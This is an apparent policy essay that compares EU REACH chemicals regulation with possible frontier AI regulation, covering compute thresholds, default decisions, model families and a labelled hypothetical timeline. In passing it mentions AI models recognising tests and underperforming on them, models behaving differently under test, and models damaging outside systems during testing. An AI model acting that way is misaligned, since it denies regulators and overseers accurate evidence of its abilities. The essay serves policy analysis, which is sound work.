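If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with a copy can keep running it after the regulator withdraws permission. Revoking permission does not have this gap for chemicals. For such models, the check has to come before release.

### Size as a trigger

Because REACH based its data requirements on tonnage, the EU could demand data without first proving a hazard, and the rule was easy to apply. But it also led officials to give less attention to small-volume chemicals. According to ECHA figures reproduced by Santos and colleagues, at the end of 2021 the agency had yet to assess or sort 77% of the substances registered at 1 to 100 tonnes, which had the least data, compared with 28% of those above 100 tonnes.

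Compute thresholds have the same strengths as REACH's tonnage thresholds and the same weakness, which is that they miss hazards below the threshold. They will miss more as training becomes more efficient. Basing duties on dangerous abilities alone would require somebody to test every model for them, including the models of thousands of small developers who pose no danger. It would also bring back the Catch-22 of American chemicals law, in which regulators needed evidence of a hazard before they could ask for evidence.

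An AI regime would do better to use compute or spending to decide who must test, and the test results to decide what the developer must do next. Small models need a separate rule, because a developer can train one on a stronger model's answers. A law could require the same tests for any model trained mainly on the outputs of a listed model, whatever its size, much as REACH set a lower first threshold for known carcinogens.

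### Who chooses the targets

When authorities can choose which hazards to list, they may choose the ones that nobody will contest. Almost half of the substances on the Candidate List in early 2020 had no registered producer or importer in Europe, though researchers disagree about why.

Other evidence of drift does not depend on that dispute. In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*, which closed an inquiry in June 2025, the Commission admits that it has become more cautious about adding substances to the Authorisation List. Its reason is that a widely used chemical brings in more applications than its staff can handle. The Ombudsman answered that administrative convenience is no reason to leave a substance off the list. Under this pressure, the most widely used chemicals are the least likely to face the strictest procedure.

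An AI regulator would feel the same pressure more strongly, because listing an ability that every leading model has would affect all the large developers at once. The remedy is to remove the regulator's discretion to leave hazards off the list. Santos and colleagues propose that every substance the EU has officially classified as causing cancer, mutations or reproductive harm should go on the Candidate List by 2027. An AI law could likewise classify any model above a published score on an agreed test as hazardous, without a further decision.

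Fixed criteria let developers design a model to score just below the line, and they prevent officials from acting early on a danger that the criteria do not describe. Defenders of the Candidate List raise the second problem when they say that the list keeps out harmful substitutes before anyone sells them. Letting officials add a model that falls short of the criteria, but not excuse one that meets them, would solve both problems.

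### Refusal and delay

Putting the burden of persuasion on the applicant achieves little if the applicant can continue its activity while officials delay a decision. The Ombudsman found that the Commission took 14.5 months on average to draft an authorisation decision, although the limit is three, and that discussions with member states could add months or years.

The Ombudsman inspected 12 applications and found that serious doubts about the evidence went unresolved for too long when the Commission could have settled them at the start. The committees' first check only established whether, in the Commission's words, "all the boxes have been ticked". The Ombudsman could not rule out that some companies filed incomplete applications to keep using the substance. She recommended that the Commission promptly dismiss applications with too little information.

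The Commission did not accept that recommendation. It blamed the number of applications, disagreements among member states and the work of applying the court judgments on the burden of proof. It also said that the committees' opinions were nearly always favourable, so companies would challenge a refusal in court. To show that it could refuse applications, it listed seven recent cases in which it had proposed doing so, two of which ended when the applicant withdrew. The Ombudsman replied that the committees' opinions do not bind the Commission, and that the courts had annulled authorisations because the Commission followed favourable opinions without weighing the doubts in them.

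Santos and colleagues would change the default so that an application counts as rejected if the Commission misses its deadline. Applicants would then have a reason to file complete evidence and press officials for a decision, whereas now their interest is to do the opposite.

The rule would penalize careful applicants when an agency is slow, and a government could block a company by never deciding on its application. In AI, a few months' wait could take up most of the period in which a developer's model is competitive. A fairer version would make the default depend on the test results. An application left undecided would be approved if the model tested below the danger threshold and refused if it tested above. Official delay would then hold back developers only where there was already evidence of a hazard.

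AI regulators would find it easier to refuse approval than REACH regulators did if they ruled before a model's release, because no customer would depend on it yet. Most REACH applicants were already using the chemical, so a refusal meant closing a plating line and dismissing workers. American regulators also acted far more often on new chemicals than on those already on sale.

### Bans that an authority must justify

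The EU's auditors put the average time to restrict a PFAS at five years, close to the median that Santos and colleagues found for restrictions in general. By the auditors' figures, the scientific stage, from submission of a dossier to ECHA's opinion, took a median of 17 months, and the political stage, from the opinion to publication of the law, took another 19.

The files that never reach this stage are the larger problem. Euro Weekly News' *Spain could feel impact as EU’s largest toxic chemicals crackdown falls behind* (2026) reports campaigners' findings that seven of the 22 cases in the Commission's restrictions roadmap had not entered the procedure, and that delays averaged about two years. Santos and colleagues counted two restrictions and one addition to the Authorisation List after ten years of substance evaluations.

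Part of the REACH experience will carry over to AI. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission restrict or recall a model, but the Commission must build its case while the model is on sale. It has had this power only since August 2026, and nobody knows how long a first recall would take.

A defender of the present procedure would say that it is slow because bans are serious. An official who can stop a product without evidence can also destroy a company by mistake, or favour its rival. Carpenter and Ezell make a related argument that an exercise ending in an imagined disaster, such as the end of the world, does not by itself justify the most restrictive response, and that regulators should also consider how people would be likely to respond.

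That is a good reason to keep the burden of persuasion on the authority, but the regime also needs a rule for what happens while the authority prepares its case. Officials could issue a temporary order that lapses unless they justify it within weeks, which would keep the burden on them. Article 129 of REACH allows such orders, and the FRONTIER Act proposes them for AI. Each order would need a stated trigger, such as an incident or a failed test, so that officials could not issue one on a hunch.

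### Families of models

The EU banned PFAS one at a time, and manufacturers switched to close chemical relatives. Legislators can expect the same in AI, where developers routinely release modified versions of a model. The case for regulating whole families of substances therefore applies to AI models too, but it is less clear what counts as a family of models. Any laboratory can identify a PFAS by its fluorinated carbon atom, but two AI models with the same dangerous ability may have no visible feature in common.

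There are two workable ways to define which models a listing covers. A definition based on descent would include every model that a developer has made by further training a listed model or by training on its outputs. Descent is easy to establish from the developer's records, but this definition would miss a model that a rival built independently. A definition based on ability would include any model that passes a certain score, including the rival's, but it relies on tests that a model may recognise and underperform on.

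A law could use both descent and test results to classify models as hazardous. A descendant of a listed model would count as hazardous unless its developer showed that the hazardous ability was gone, and an unrelated model would count only if tests found the ability. Carpenter and Ezell add a practical reason to define model families well. Drug regulators can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Reports on one AI model are evidence about another only if the two are similar enough, and customers' modifications make this hard to judge.

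Makers of fluoropolymers object that a group ban treats harmless members like dangerous ones. Grouping AI models by descent has the same problem, since a developer may train a dangerous model further to remove the dangerous ability. Letting developers prove that the ability is gone answers most of the objection but requires more testing. A group rule also needs interim measures for its most dangerous members, because nobody began a new EU procedure against any single PFAS while the proposal to restrict PFAS as a group was pending.

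### Thresholds that can change

The revision of REACH failed, so the rules in its articles stay as they are. The Commission can still update the rules in the annexes through a committee, as the Council of the EU has suggested for recently created hazard classes.

AI legislators have more reason than REACH's drafters to plan for revising thresholds, because a compute threshold becomes outdated within a few years. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, cites the legal scholar Ebers's complaint that the AI Act's risk categories are predefined and inflexible. Putting the thresholds in an annex with a fixed review date at least avoids a full legislative battle each time they need to change.

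A regulator with the power to update rules can also use it to weaken them. Miranda Bogen's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes a recent memo in which the deputy administrator of the US Environmental Protection Agency told staff to stop using IRIS, the programme that has assessed the dangers of individual chemicals for nearly forty years, and to leave such assessments to the agency's policy offices. This did not require amending a statute. Companies that plan a training run a year ahead would also dislike a threshold that could change in the meantime.

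An automatic adjustment would answer both complaints better than a discretionary one. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations should fall to about 3.5 × 10²⁵ after a year. The law could set that schedule in advance and require the regulator to publish its reasons for departing from it in either direction. Raising a threshold can also be justified, for example when defenders have caught up with an ability that used to be dangerous. A body with no part in the final decision should measure the rate of improvement, for the same reason that REACH separates ECHA's scientists from the Commission.

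### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a chemical's toxicity, a model's abilities can change after testing, when a company trains it further or connects it to other software. That company is often not the one that built the model. As Carpenter and Ezell point out, such companies tend to have less money, expertise and information about how the model works, so they may be unable to test it properly. A regulator would have to tie each finding to a specific version and set of tools, and require new tests when either changes. The ten-year registrations that the Commission once considered for chemicals would last far too long.

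AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) argues that industries where technology changes slowly are probably the wrong place to look for methods, and recommends financial markets as a model for speed. It also notes that many AI risks involve an adversary. REACH's safety assessments cover how workers and consumers come into contact with a chemical in the uses a company has identified, but not what a determined attacker would do with it, which is the central question for a model that can write malicious software. Cybersecurity has better methods for this. But the article recommends environmental risk management for harms that fall on the public instead of the company, which are the harms chemicals law deals with. The argument therefore counts against copying REACH's pace and its method of estimating exposure, and much less against copying how it divides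 the burden of proof.

REACH exempts research because a pilot plant exposes few people. Events in the summer of 2026 showed that AI models can damage outside systems during testing. An AI law therefore has to apply before release, with rules on security, internet access during tests, and the developer's own use of the model.

An AI regulator would have far fewer files to check than ECHA, which supervises more than 20,000 substances and must by law check at least a fifth of the dossiers. *Certified Safe* argues that the pool of frontier models is small because dangerous abilities require large investments. If five developers each released a new model every six months, the regulator would receive ten files a year. ECHA completed 190 full checks in 2025. Even if one AI file took ten times as much work as a chemical dossier, an office about half the size of ECHA's checking operation could examine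 every file.

This advantage may not last. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval of individual products depends partly on a few large firms dominating the industry. They write that the rising cost of training could keep frontier AI concentrated in a few firms, but that more efficient methods could let in many smaller organisations. A small caseload also does not guarantee thorough checks. The British regulator, HSE, concentrates on the few dossiers for substances new since 2021, because most of the others still contain little data. Yet it had 19 checks unfinished at the end of 2025.

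The most serious difference between chemicals and AI is how fast harm can occur. Chemicals usually do their damage over years, so even a slow regulator can prevent much of it. The EU proposed a general ban on PFAS after about 80 years of production, and a ban would still reduce future harm. A first AI catastrophe could happen in days and leave nothing to correct. Other AI harms build up gradually, as chemical harms do. Bogen gives the example of a hiring system that consistently ranks some candidates lower. Gradually stricter duties make sense for these harms, much as they do under REACH. For a catastrophe, the last step has to be triggered by an ability or a near miss, because acting after the harm would be too late.

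### One model on two timetables

An invented example shows how much the pace matters. A developer trains a model with slightly more than 10²⁶ calculations and files its safety data in month 0. In month 6, outside researchers show that with better tools the model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help, which puts it above a capability threshold. In month 9 a customer's copy breaks into a hospital's computers and shuts down part of the network.

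The first timetable uses REACH's actual durations, with three weeks for the completeness check and the medians from Santos and colleagues for listing and restriction. The second uses invented deadlines and automatic triggers.

| Event | At REACH's pace | With automatic triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0: the developer files | On sale after three weeks, with no judgement on the tests | On sale after 30 days, if officials accept the tests |
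| Month 6: researchers find the dangerous ability | Listed in month 12, still on sale | Safeguards or withdrawal within 14 days, and a ruling on the safety case within 60 |
| Month 9: the hospital attack | A restriction takes effect in month 76 | Suspension within 72 hours, then a justified order within 45 days or the suspension lapses |

Converting months into model generations requires a release rate. Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and testing Claude Opus 5 by September 2026, with at least versions 4.7 and 4.8 in between. That is at least three new versions in 16 months, or about one every five months, which is consistent with the claim in AI Frontiers that a new model arrives every few months. The calculation here uses a slightly slower rate for the developer, one generation every six months.

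At REACH's pace, the restriction arrives 67 months after the attack, by which time the developer has released 11 more generations, compared with none under automatic triggers. Even the fastest restriction that Santos and colleagues recorded, on cadmium, took two years and four months, or about five generations. Their total rises to 19 years and three months, or 38 generations, when they include the evaluation steps, assuming five years for a compliance check and seven for a substance evaluation. They acknowledge that the steps partly overlap, so 67 months is the fairer figure.

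By the time the ban took effect, developers that had never had to file anything could also build the same model, because matching it would take less compute than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. If the compute needed halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 330 in 67 months, to some 3 × 10²³. If it halves every 14 months, the slow end of the estimate by Ho and colleagues, it falls to about 3.6 × 10²⁴. In the 45 days of the other timetable, it falls by about 12% at the eight-month rate.

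The faster timetable could also have prevented the attack. If officials had refused the safety case in month 8, the model would have been off the market a month before the attack. The Candidate List entry in month 12 comes too late, and it would not have stopped sales anyway.

But the fast version works only under generous assumptions. Officials and the developer have to accept the researchers' test as evidence on the day it appears, and no agreed test exists yet. The regulator needs people who can judge a safety case in 60 days, whereas Santos and colleagues found that ECHA's committees took a median of 13 months to give an opinion on an application for authorisation. False alarms would also do more harm than they do under REACH. A 45-day suspension matters little for a chemical that sells for decades, but it takes up a quarter of a model's six months as the newest generation. Suspending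 every suspicious model would do real damage, so the triggers would have to be narrow and would miss some hazardous models.

### Objections to gradual duties of any kind

Some critics think no system that scales duties to evidence of hazard is strict enough, because a test or an accident may reveal the worst dangers only when it is too late to act. *Taking control* proposed a prohibition for this reason.

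The REACH record gives this view considerable support. Companies adapted to the law, the revision failed, and doubt about hazards mostly favoured companies already selling chemicals. Santos and colleagues concluded that the EU wrongly presumes chemicals to be harmless, and they want officials to presume a hazard when a company fails to show there is none. AI regulation also lacks agreed thresholds for increasing duties. According to *Bounding the Black Box*, no major regulatory framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or said how anyone could verify that a system meets the standard. Duties that grow with evidence are hard to defend without agreement on how much evidence is enough.

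A ban, however, would need most of the same rules and administration, including a register with real checks. Regulators would have to define the models it covers, find out who is training them, adjust the threshold as training gets cheaper, and decide what evidence would lift the ban. Supporters of a ban and supporters of evidence-based duties differ mainly over whether tests can find a dangerous ability before it causes harm. If tests can, a rule that stops a model at a capability threshold is in effect a ban that applies when it is needed. If they can't, those who want a ban now are right that an evidence-based system will act too late. The findings so far on models that behave differently under test are not reassuring.

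The opposite complaint is that such a regime would slow down a useful technology to guard against harms that may never come. Carpenter and Ezell summarise the libertarian version of this argument, that self-regulation, intellectual property law, duties of care and lawsuits by injured people can deal with AI harms without prior approval. They answer that many industries already use these tools alongside approval, so having them is no reason to reject it. Lawsuits also work poorly against the largest harms, since no company could pay for a catastrophe.

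The evidence from chemicals is mixed. Many companies said REACH had reduced their capacity to innovate, yet companies registered more new substances a year than under the old law. Neither finding measures the harm a delay would do in AI, where a month matters more than in chemicals. Some of that harm would fall only on the developer, because customers could use a rival's model while a regulator held one back. The public would lose only what the delayed model did better than its rivals, but that loss would be real if the model would have helped to develop a medicine.

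Critics who worry about innovation have a stronger argument when they point to the cost of compliance. A large developer can keep a compliance department ready to meet a 14-day deadline, but a new company can't. Thresholds based on spending, like those in the FRONTIER Act, reduce this problem by exempting new companies until they are large. They also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, so a law that uses them still needs the power to designate individual models and officials willing to use it.
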